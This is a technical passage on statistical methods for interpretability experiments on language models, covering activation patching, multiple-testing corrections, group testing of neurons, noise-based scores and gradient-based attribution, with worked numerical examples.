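If the effects on four prompts are 2, −2, 1 and −1, the signed average is 0, the absolute average is 1.5 and the squared average is 2.5. The signed average shows whether a component helps on balance. The other two show whether it affects the output in either direction, and squaring gives more weight to large effects.

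Kramár and colleagues measure the cancellation with a ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_m I_m\right|}{\sum_m |I_m|}$$

which is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as in the example. They report that effects often cancel across prompts for indirect object identification, and for this reason they average absolute values when they estimate effects from gradients.

Effects can also cancel between components. Wang sorted the heads of Pythia-410M into those that support the correct label and those that suppress it. On one task, removing eight supporting heads changed the log-probability difference by −0.25, and removing six suppressing heads changed it by +0.29. Removing all 14 left it almost unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have hidden both effects.

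Dividing each prompt's effect by its total effect before averaging can give a very different result from dividing the summed effects. Suppose noise lowers the output probability by 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and restoration raises it by 0.10 and 0.01. The average of the two recovery ratios is 60%, but the total gain divided by the total loss is 22%. Wang averages ratios and drops pairs of prompts whose total effect is too small. This leaves between 96 and 121 of 200 pairs, so the results describe only the prompts on which the corruption worked.

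### How many prompts and how many draws

When the intervention includes random noise, effects vary between prompts and also between noise draws on the same prompt. Let $V_p$ be the variance between prompts, after averaging over all possible draws, and $V_n$ the variance between draws on one prompt. With $M$ independent prompts and $K$ draws for each, the variance of the mean effect is

$$\frac{V_p}{M} + \frac{V_n}{MK}$$

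The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose $V_p = 0.04$ and $V_n = 0.09$. A thousand prompts with ten draws each give a standard error of 0.007, while 10,000 prompts with one draw each give 0.0036 for the same number of noisy runs. Extra draws reduce only the second term, so with a thousand prompts the standard error would stay above 0.0063 however many draws were used.

Several draws make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs $C_p$ and each further draw costs $C_d$, the best number of draws per prompt is

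$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_n\,C_p}{V_p\,C_d}}$$

With the variances above, the best number of draws per prompt is 1.5 if adding a prompt takes as much time as a draw, and 15 if someone has to write and check each prompt, which takes a hundred times as long. The ten draws used in causal tracing would suit the second case better. Estimating $V_n$ also requires at least two draws on some prompts.

The formula assumes independent prompts, but prompts built from the same template are not independent. Vig and colleagues' 2,873 prompts came from 17 templates. If the variance of the mean effect between templates were 0.01, the standard error of the average effect over templates in general could not fall below $\sqrt{0.01/17}$, or about 0.024, however many professions they inserted into the 17 templates.

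Averaging absolute effects requires more draws per prompt than averaging signed effects. Suppose a component's average effect is zero on every prompt, but the effects of single draws have a standard deviation of 0.3 (the square root of $V_n$). If the effects are Gaussian, the average absolute effect with one draw per prompt is about 0.24, and adding prompts does not reduce it. Averaging ten draws on each prompt before taking the absolute value lowers it to about 0.08. For squared effects, replacing each square with the product of the effects from two independent draws on the same prompt removes this bias exactly, because the random errors average out.

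This correction is for noise in the prompt. When an experimenter adds small noise to the component itself, the scatter between draws is the signal, and averaging would remove it.

### Comparing components on the same draws

For a ranking, the experimenter needs the difference between two components' effects more than either effect alone. Its variance in a single run is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_A - \Delta_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)$$

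If two components are tested with separate prompts and noise draws, the covariance between their effects is zero. If each effect has a variance of 0.13, as in the example, the difference between them has a variance of 0.26. If using the same prompts and noise gives the effects a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference drops to 0.052, and a fifth as many runs give the same precision. Sharing both is easy in causal tracing, because the same noisy prompt can be used when restoring each component in turn. When the noise is added to the components themselves, each component needs its own noise, so most of the gain has to come from sharing prompts.

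Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends such paired comparisons as part of a method for computing confidence intervals for intervention results. However, sharing draws across components means their errors are no longer independent, because an unlucky set of draws shifts the estimates for many components in the same direction.

### Confidence intervals and early stopping

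With many prompts, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. For the 10,000 prompts above, that is ±0.007. If every score lies between 0 and 1, an interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution has a half-width of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent tests and $\delta$ the permitted error rate, here 0.05. A half-width of 0.05 takes 738 tests, and 0.01 takes about 18,400.

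Both intervals require the experimenter to fix the number of tests in advance. An experimenter who checks the interval after every hundred tests and stops as soon as it excludes zero will report a nonexistent effect much more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. A simple version divides the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points, which increases the half-width at 2,000 tests from 0.030 to 0.070.

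A second version in the same paper starts with an imaginary capital of 1 for each candidate value of the mean and bets against that value on every new observation. If the value is correct, its capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any value whose capital reaches 20. The remaining values form the confidence interval, which shrinks quickly when the scores vary little. For groups of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, restoring the group recovered 96 to 97% of the logit difference, and the interval's half-width after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

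Asiaee clips the scores to between 0 and 1. This is harmless for recoveries near 1 but can distort the average for weak or harmful components. If restoring a head changes recovery by +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the rest, clipping raises the average from 0 to 0.1. A head that always lowers recovery would score 0.

### Thresholds and false discoveries

The two-standard-deviation rule compares a head with the other heads and ignores sampling error. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were Gaussian noise, about seven would pass. The rule also becomes stricter as more heads matter. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the heads have the same large effect and the rest have none. Each important head is then $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the average, which is more than two only if $p$ is below 20%. With 29 equally important heads out of 144, the rule would detect none of them.

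Testing each effect against its own standard error avoids this, but with many components, some will pass by chance. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If none of them mattered, a test at the 5% level would select about 1,800. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons, for which the same level would give about 316 false discoveries on average.

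The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 36,864 neurons, an effect must be about 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected components. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which $p_{(i)} \le iq/m$, and selects everything up to that point. Wang uses it with $q = 0.10$. Its guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between tests, and components measured on the same prompts and draws are dependent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version used for the biological neurons covers any dependence, but it divides the limit $iq/m$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 11 for 36,864 tests.

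*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a language model with random weights for correlations between its activations on 300 film-review sentences and the sentiment of each sentence. Without correction for multiple tests, several correlations were "significant" although the model had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon that produced similar results. Correcting for multiple tests removes such findings. For effects that survive the correction, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on a randomised network, because an effect can be large compared with chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing.

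Statistical significance alone is a weak criterion for neural networks, because almost every neuron has some effect, and even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough prompts. Wang therefore also required a minimum effect size. Depending on the setting, 12 to 23 heads had significant effects, and 11 to 15 of those met the minimum. Kramár and colleagues reverse the test to check whether they have missed anything important. Their null hypothesis is that some remaining component has an effect of at least $\theta$, and they look for the smallest $\theta$ at which they can reject it.

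Selected components can also be compared with random ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected sets of heads in image-and-text models with 20 random sets from the same layers. Most of the selected sets mattered more than every random set, but four sets chosen by attention from the last token did not. For one of those four, the reported p-value of 1.00 implies that all 20 random sets mattered at least as much. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so this check cannot support a correction for many tests.

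### New prompts and resampled prompts

The bias from reporting the largest effect grows with the number of components. Among 36,864 neurons with no effect and independent errors, the largest measured effect would typically be about 4.2 standard errors above zero. The same neuron's effect would average zero if measured again on new prompts. Wang used 192 prompts to find candidate heads, 200 pairs of prompts to decide which supported the answer, and 500 more prompts to measure the effect of removing them. The results on the last set confirmed the direction of the effects in all six settings. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, registered their criteria before repeating a test of two GPT-2 small heads on 24 new prompts. The result met the criteria in all eight sentence templates.

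The most detailed study of stability so far is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025). They measured the exact effects of the connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They call this high variability, but averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 5% of the mean. Keeping only the top-scoring connections is less reliable, because many connections score near the cutoff and small errors determine which of them are kept.

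To see how much this matters, the researchers resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the important connections each time, using gradient scores, which vary more than exact effects. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two results was 0.56, measured as the number of connections in both results divided by the number in either. For two sets of 100 connections, that means sharing about 72. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8, or about 89 shared connections out of 100, to call a result stable.

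In a version of Llama-3.2-1B, switching from a sum over prompts to a median, and from mean replacement values to values from another prompt, changed the result from 28 connections to 10, with only 3 in common. The low overlap is partly due to the different sizes, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated because they were made together. When Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 small's embeddings at nine levels from 0.01 to 5, the selected connections also changed with the noise level, and the overlap between results was most erratic around 0.2. They recommend reporting results over a range of noise levels.

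Resampling can also serve to select components. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete prompts at random, repeat the search many times, and keep a component only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the results. They exclude it if it is absent from more than $\tau$ of them, and otherwise leave it undecided. If each prompt has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion, they prove, at a chosen confidence level, that the decisions they do make would survive any

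$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or substitutions of prompts. With $\tau = 0.95$ and 90% of prompts deleted each time, that is five changes. On GPT-2 small, their circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at the same or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only the stability of the selection, and a flawed measure can be perfectly stable. With all the names replaced, probability could leave out both negative name movers on every subsample.

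## The cost of testing neurons singly and in groups

Testing components one at a time takes a separate run for every combination of component, prompt and noise draw. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 1,000 prompts and ten draws, that is 1.44 million runs of a small model. Neurons are far more numerous. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 MLP neurons, or 352,256 in total, so the same experiment takes

$$352{,}256 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 \approx 3.5 \text{ billion runs}$$

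A run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts of 20 tokens, 3.5 billion runs need about $10^{21}$ operations. A processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would take 38 days to produce one ranking for one task at one noise level.

This count assumes that the experimenter adds noise at all tokens at once. Testing each token separately multiplies the number of runs by the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each combination once would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or two thirds of the number used to train the model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

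### Cheaper tests of single neurons

"Batch" has two meanings in this work. An experimenter can stack 64 copies of a prompt, change a different neuron in each copy, and process the stack together. This is much faster than 64 separate runs because the processor loads each weight once for the whole stack, but the amount of arithmetic is the same. The 38 days above is already the time for a fully occupied processor. An experimenter can also change many neurons in a single run. This takes fewer runs, but it mixes the neurons' effects, which then have to be separated.

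Stacking can distort measurements, because rounding errors can depend on how many copies the processor handles at once. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three small language models using a 16-bit number format. Yavuz repeated some of the measurements with a different batch size and without stored intermediate results, and the largest change was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Many single neurons have smaller effects than that, so Yavuz included an unmodified copy of the prompt in every batch and measured effects against it.

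Starting each run at the perturbed layer saves arithmetic. Noise on a neuron in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged from the clean run. The experimenter can store the clean residual stream after layer 20, add the noise multiplied by the neuron's output vector, and compute only layers 21 to 32. If every layer has the same number of neurons, a test requires computing an average of 15.5 of the 32 layers. All the copies in a stack should have their noise in the same layer to get this saving. If the noise is at a single token, the earlier tokens are unchanged too, so the average computation falls to about a quarter of the full run.

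Because the noise on a neuron is a single number, the experimenter can also reduce the number of runs by choosing the noise values instead of drawing them at random. One standard rule evaluates the output at $a - \sqrt{3}s$, $a$ and $a + \sqrt{3}s$, and averages the squared changes with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. This gives the true average whenever the squared change is a polynomial in the noise of degree five or less. For the earlier example of $F(a) = 3a + a^2$ at $a = 1$ with $s = 0.5$, it gives the exact value, 6.4375. The middle point is the clean run, so each neuron needs two new runs instead of ten. The rule is unreliable near a sharp bend such as a ReLU's threshold, and noise on a head's 64 outputs would need many more points.

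Most neurons have small effects, so testing all of them equally often wastes computation. One method that Kramár and colleagues compare alternates between trying every remaining neuron on one more prompt and fully testing those with the largest average effects so far. Suppose an experimenter tests all 352,256 neurons on ten prompts with one draw each, then tests the top 1% on 1,000 prompts with ten draws each. This takes about 39 million runs, 90 times fewer than the 3.5 billion needed to test every neuron as thoroughly as the top 1%. However, the first round will probably miss a neuron that matters only on rare prompts.

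### Random subsets

Group methods go further by changing many neurons in each run. They assume that effects are additive, so that changing a set of neurons $\eta$ has about the same effect as the sum of changing each one alone:

$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n)$$

In each run of the subsampling method of Kramár and colleagues, the experimenter selects a random set of neurons, including each neuron independently with probability $p$. The experimenter then replaces the activations of the selected neurons with their values from a reference prompt and records the change in the output. The estimated effect of neuron $n$ is the average change for sets that contain it minus the average change for sets that do not.

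If two neurons have effects of 3 and 1, changing both has an effect of 4, changing only the first has an effect of 3, changing only the second has an effect of 1, and changing neither has no effect. The two runs that change the first neuron average 3.5 and the other two average 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$. The same four runs give $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$ for the second neuron. Every run contributes to the estimate for every neuron, including those it does not change.

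With random sets, the other neurons' effects do not balance out exactly. If effects are additive and all $m$ runs use the same prompt, the standard error for neuron $n$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq n} I(j)^2}$$

The probability $p$ does not appear in this formula. Below one half, a larger $p$ gives more sets that contain $n$, but it also makes the total effects of the sets vary more, and the two cancel. Rounding errors, however, affect every run whatever the size of the set. Errors with variance $V_0$ add $V_0/(p(1-p)m)$ to the variance of the estimate, or about $101V_0/m$ at $p = 0.01$, so very small sets are a poor choice when rounding errors are large.

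Interactions are a reason to keep $p$ small. Let $\sigma_{nj}$ be the interaction between neurons $n$ and $j$, meaning the effect of changing both minus the sum of their separate effects. If there are no interactions among three or more neurons, Kramár and colleagues prove that the average estimate is

$$E[\hat I(n)] = I(n) + p\sum_{j \neq n}\sigma_{nj}$$

Each other neuron is in the set with probability $p$, so the estimate includes, on average, a fraction $p$ of its interaction with $n$. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.2 by itself and an interaction of 0.01 with each of 1,000 others. The average estimate is 0.3 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.03$. Kramár and colleagues used these two values of $p$ after finding that larger ones consistently did worse. Even at $p = 0.01$, each run would change about 3,500 of Llama-2-7B's neurons.

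Whether the extra term is an error depends on the question. The estimate is the neuron's average effect in a model where a share $p$ of the other neurons has already changed. For a component that takes over when others fail, this average can be more informative than its effect in an intact model, which may be close to zero.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) also changes random subsets, but it fits a linear regression to the outputs and takes each component's coefficient as its contribution. If effects are exactly additive and there are enough runs, the regression recovers them without the sampling error of the difference in means, because it accounts for which other components were in each set. But an ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as components, unless the researcher adds an assumption, such as that most effects are zero. Regression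 also does not remove the bias from interactions, because its coefficients, like the difference in means, are averages over sets in which other components have changed.

### Fixed blocks and hierarchies of blocks

Kramár and colleagues also tried dividing the neurons at random into fixed blocks. They changed one whole block per run, ranked the blocks by the size of their effects, and then tested individual neurons, starting with those in the highest-ranked block.

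The best block size balances the number of blocks to test against the number of neurons to test singly afterwards. Suppose that ten of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons matter, each in a different block, and the rest have no effect. Testing all blocks of size $B$ takes $36{,}864/B$ runs, and testing every neuron in the ten important blocks takes $10B$ more. The total is about 18,500 runs with blocks of 2, about 1,200 with blocks of 60, and about 2,600 with blocks of 250. The minimum is near $B = \sqrt{36{,}864/10} \approx 61$. Kramár and colleagues tried five sizes between 2 and 250.

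A hierarchy of blocks reduces the number of runs further. The experimenter tests large blocks, splits the one with the largest effect into smaller blocks, tests those, and continues down to single neurons. If each block has $B$ parts and only one neuron matters, finding it among $N$ neurons takes about

$$B\log_B N = \frac{B}{\ln B}\,\ln N$$

runs. The factor $B/\ln B$ is smallest at $B = e \approx 2.72$, so among whole numbers three is best, and Kramár and colleagues used three. Ten levels of three are enough for GPT-2 small's neurons, so 30 runs would find the important one.

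Testing neurons in groups is harder in real models because the unimportant neurons have small effects that add up. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 and random signs. In a block of 60 neurons, their sum typically has a size of about 0.4, so an important neuron with an effect of 1 usually stands out. In a block of 12,288, a third of the model's neurons, the sum typically has a size of about 5.5, so it is almost impossible to tell from the block's total effect whether it contains an important neuron. Starting with smaller blocks avoids most of this problem but requires more tests. Two important neurons with opposite effects can also cancel out if they are in the same block, and the search will then leave that block until last.

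For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend testing components in fixed blocks when testing them one by one takes too much compute and gradient scores may be inaccurate, for example with whole layers on long prompts. For many pairs, they recommend testing random subsets. Block methods have to repeat their measurements on every pair, whereas subsampling can use a new pair in each run and average over prompts and subsets at once.

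### Noise on every neuron at once

Gaussian noise makes another group method possible. The experimenter adds independent noise to all neurons in the same run, then checks which neurons' noise rises and falls with the output. Let $\epsilon_{i,k}$ be the noise on neuron $i$ in run $k$, with standard deviation $s$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the output. After $K$ runs, the score of neuron $i$ is

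$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\Delta_k\,\epsilon_{i,k}}{s^2}$$

Suppose the output is linear, so that $\Delta = \sum_j g_j\epsilon_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for neuron $j$. Multiplying by $\epsilon_i$ gives one term $g_i\epsilon_i^2$, which averages to $g_i s^2$, and many terms $g_j\epsilon_j\epsilon_i$, which average to zero because the noise is independent. Dividing by $s^2$ leaves $g_i$.

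For a curved output $F$, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\frac{E[\Delta\,\epsilon_i]}{s^2} = E\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a + \epsilon)\right]$$

The score therefore estimates the gradient averaged over the noisy activations around $a$, which is the gradient of a smoothed version of $F$. Smoothing can reveal effects where the ordinary gradient is zero. In the earlier example, $F(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$, the smoothed gradient at $a = 0$ with $s = 1$ is about 0.16, which is the probability that the noise exceeds 1.

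The cost of this method depends on how many neurons matter. With a linear output, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2 + g_i^2}{K}}$$

where $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared gradients of all the neurons. Take 1,000 neurons, of which ten have an effect of 1 per unit of noise and the rest have none. After 100 runs, the standard error for an important neuron is $\sqrt{11/100} \approx 0.33$. If all 1,000 neurons have an effect of 1, the same precision takes $1{,}001/0.11 = 9{,}100$ runs. Testing each neuron separately would take only 1,000 runs and, with a linear output, would give the exact values.

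A standard error of 0.33 is too large for a final ranking but small enough for a shortlist. If the experimenter keeps every neuron with a score above 0.5, the list will contain about nine of the ten important neurons and about 56 others. Testing those 65 individually brings the total to about 165 runs instead of 1,000.

Ren and colleagues, who studied training, likewise found that the variance of such estimates grows with the number of perturbed units. They also found that the whole variance shrinks as the batch grows if each example gets independent noise, but part of it never shrinks if all examples share the same noise. Independent noise is easy to add to activations because every example still passes through the same weights, whereas adding it to the weights would require a different weight matrix for each example.

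To reduce the variance, Ren and colleagues suggest adding no noise to ReLU units that are off, because their gradients are zero. That makes sense for training, but a search for important neurons would lose the advantage of smoothing, which can give a unit that is off on the original prompt a nonzero score, such as the 0.16 above.

Joint noise handles interactions between pairs of neurons better than random subsets do. Suppose the output contains a term $c\,a_i a_j$. The two neurons' noise then contributes $c\,\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ to the change in output. Multiplying this by $\epsilon_i$ gives a term that averages to zero, because the noise on neuron $j$ is as often positive as negative. The interaction therefore makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them. Replacing activations with reference values always moves them in the same direction on a given pair of prompts, so the interaction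 does not average out. More complicated interactions can still bias the noise method, and the bias grows with $s$.

The total noise grows with the number of neurons. At the same $s$, the noise vector for 1,000 neurons is about 32 times as long as the one for a single neuron, so the experimenter has to use a smaller $s$ to keep the model working normally, which gives less smoothing. Runs with noise in the first layer also have to start at that layer, so they can't save computation by starting later. If the experimenter only needs the gradient at the original activations, one backward pass computes it for all neurons, which is why attribution patching usually takes less computation.

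### How well effects add up

Several experiments have compared the effect of changing components all at once to the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made this comparison for the windows of layers used in causal tracing, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) for attention heads that can replace one another, and Yavuz for groups of 12 neurons.

| Experiment | Joint effect divided by the sum of single effects |
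|---|---|
| Restoring 3 neighbouring MLP layers, GPT-2 XL (ratio of peaks) | 1.40 |
| Restoring 5 neighbouring MLP layers | 1.75 |
| Restoring 10 neighbouring MLP layers | 1.59 |
| Removing 11 name movers and backup heads, GPT-2 small | 1.94 |
| Removing random heads, same number | about 1 |
| Zeroing neurons, Qwen3-0.6B (fitted slope) | 1.00 |
| Copying neuron values from another question, three models (fitted slopes) | 0.78 to 0.83 |

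Zhang and Nanda used the original settings of causal tracing, including probability as the output measure. They restored the MLP layers at the last subject token one at a time, summed the effects over each window of layers, and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring a whole window at once. When they varied the window size, the corruption and the output measure, the highest whole-window effect was typically still at least 20% larger than the highest sum.

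Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Restoring the whole window may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. Measuring the effect in probability can produce a similar gap even when the layers do not interact. Suppose each of two layers adds 1 to the logit difference between the right answer and a single alternative, and the right answer starts at 5%. Restoring either layer raises it to 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points, while restoring both raises it to 28%, a gain of 23 points. The joint effect is 1.53 times the sum, although the effects on the logit difference are additive. The use of probability cannot explain the gaps that remain when the effect is measured in logit difference. Zhang and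 Nanda advise restoring single layers first and using windows only when single layers have small effects.

The heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* behave differently because some of them are backups. Removing the three main name movers lowers the logit margin by only 0.28, since the backup heads take over. Removing all 11 heads together lowers it by 1.30, but their separate effects add up to only 0.67, about half as much.

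A ratio above 1 can mean different things for restoration and disruption. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no effect but removing both loses the answer, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings back the whole answer, so the joint effect is half the sum. If both heads are necessary, the pattern is reversed. The ratios for the MLP layers therefore suggest that the layers depend on each other, whereas the ratio for the name movers suggests that those heads substitute for each other.

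Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In the main experiment, the models answered two-step questions. One, whose answer is "Scar", involves first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from the simpler question about the main character, which often changed the answer to "Simba". The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the subsets' effects well, with $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90, but most subsets had a smaller effect than the sum.

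Slopes of about 0.8 are possible even though only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a clear interaction. A group of 12 has 66 pairs, so an average interaction of less than 1% of the full group's effect is enough to produce such a slope, and Yavuz counted only interactions above 5%. A set of thousands of neurons has many more pairs whose small interactions could add up.

The way Yavuz chose the neurons probably favours additivity. In the two-step experiment, half of each group had the strongest individual effects and the rest had the highest gradient scores. A neuron that matters only when others are missing would rank low on both measures. The results still show that a group can contain more neurons than are needed to change the preferred answer. On the *Lion King* question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases where the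 full group changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, always pairing neurons from different layers. It checked whether the interactions explain the gap between the single-neuron effects and the full effect on each prompt. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and the paper concludes that interactions are noise that an additive ranking can ignore. The evidence is weak because, with only 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6.

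Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of perturbing several components equals the sum of their single effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For 12 components, that is 4,083 interaction terms. Their example from GPT-2 small shows how misleading sums can be. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference for indirect object identification by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Once the circuit's heads had been replaced, replacing the other 118 as well raised the logit difference by about 1.

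### Searching for the best set

When components interact, the ten that are best individually might not form the best set of ten. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and therefore about $10^{19}$ possible sets of ten, far too many to test. Yan and colleagues, in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, mapped the interactions between pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 small, and between pairs of its MLP layers. They found clear positive and negative interactions in both maps, so they looked for a method of searching over whole sets.

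The simplest method, top-$k$, tests each of $N$ components once and keeps the best $S$, so it misses interactions between them. Greedy search starts with the best component and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the current set. It accounts for interactions with the components already chosen, but needs almost $NS$ runs when $S$ is much smaller than $N$.

Yan and colleagues replace the choice between changing a component and leaving it alone with a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, called a soft mask. The component's output becomes

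$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h_i'$$

where $h_i$ is the output that the component computes in the current run and $h_i'$ is its value from another prompt. At 0.5, the component's output is halfway between the two. The model's output now changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust all $N$ numbers at once. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

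where $\ell$ is the effect that the researchers want to maximise. The second term favours small sets, and the third pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. All masks start at 0.5, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increase during the search. It stops when no more than $S$ components have a mask above 0.5.

They compared the methods on WinoGender, a set of 44 prompts about pronouns and occupations. The score measures how far a set of heads shifts the model's preference between two continuations. Each run in the table covers all 44 prompts.

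| Method, GPT-2 medium | Runs | Minutes | Score with 10% of heads | Score with 40% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 1,000 | 7.23 | 0.138 | 0.173 |
| Top-$k$ | 384 | 2.76 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Greedy | about 47,000 | 357.28 | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| Soft masks | gradient steps | 1.56 | 0.203 | 0.233 |

Soft masks were 1.76 times faster than top-$k$ and 229 times faster than greedy search, and they scored close to greedy search. Their speed advantage over top-$k$ depends on the size of the model. In GPT-2 small, top-$k$ was faster, taking 0.50 minutes compared with 0.79 for soft masks. The timings don't include the effort of choosing $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the learning rate for soft masks.

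For heads, considering interactions helped modestly. In GPT-2 medium, soft masks scored 6% higher than top-$k$ with a tenth of the heads and 14% higher with 40% of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, top-$k$ did better with a tenth of the heads, scoring 0.450 to the soft masks' 0.366. But the top-$k$ score fell to 0.366 when the set grew to 40% of the heads, so adding heads with good individual scores made the set worse.

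The differences were much larger for neurons, which Yan and colleagues define as the coordinates of each MLP layer's output. On Vig and colleagues' prompts about professions, top-$k$ took 17 hours in GPT-2 medium and soft masks took about four minutes. Selecting up to 5% of the neurons, top-$k$ reached a score of 103 and soft masks reached 68 million. The score is a ratio of probabilities, and a value as large as 68 million means the search has driven one pronoun's probability almost to zero. This result shows that neurons can interact strongly when an optimiser can combine activations from two prompts. However, it is poor evidence that the selected neurons produce the model's ordinary gender bias, because the model may never combine those activations when it processes a real sentence.

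## Estimating the same effects from gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components together, by treating the output measure as a straight-line function of each activation. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the clean run, $a'$ its value on a reference prompt, and $F$ everything the model computes from that activation. The exact effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is $F(a') - F(a)$. The first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

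$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla F(a)$$

The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the output measure, summed over the coordinates if the activation is a vector. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* (2022) as a fast way to find components worth testing properly. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to delete.

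### Three passes for a pair of prompts

The experimenter runs the clean prompt and the reference prompt once each and stores every activation. A backward pass through the clean run then gives the gradient of the output measure with respect to every activation in that run. Training uses the same algorithm, but here the experimenter keeps the gradients for activations rather than weights. After these three passes, computing each component's score takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

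A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes per pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt has 120,000 combinations of head and token. Nanda estimates that the gradient method takes 30,000 times less computation than activation patching in this case. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all tokens together, then patch individual tokens only for the heads that matter.

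The formula also works for restoration, using the gradient from the corrupted run. In the earlier three-node example, the intact prompt gives $Y = 1 + 5Z$, so changing $Z$ from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of $-2 \times 5 = -10$. The corrupted prompt gives $Y = 3Z$, so changing $Z$ from 0 to 2 has an estimated effect of $2 \times 3 = 6$. Both estimates are exact because $Y$ is linear in $Z$ when $X$ is fixed, even though $Y$ contains a product of $X$ and $Z$.

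The estimated scores of components in the same layer can be added. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each token. Adding scores across layers can count the same effect twice. Suppose a head in layer 7 affects the model's output only by raising the output of a head in layer 8. If each head gets a score of 1, the sum is 2, but replacing both heads' outputs changes the model's output by only 1.

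The same three passes can score connections between components. To score a connection from one head to a later one, the experimenter multiplies the change in the earlier head's output by the gradient at the later head's input. This takes one product per token for each input of the later head, instead of a new run. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that can be scored this way.

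### Gradient times activation

If the replacement value is zero, the estimated effect is $-a\,F'(a)$. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and call the result gradient times activation. It estimates how much the output measure would fall if the activation were zero.

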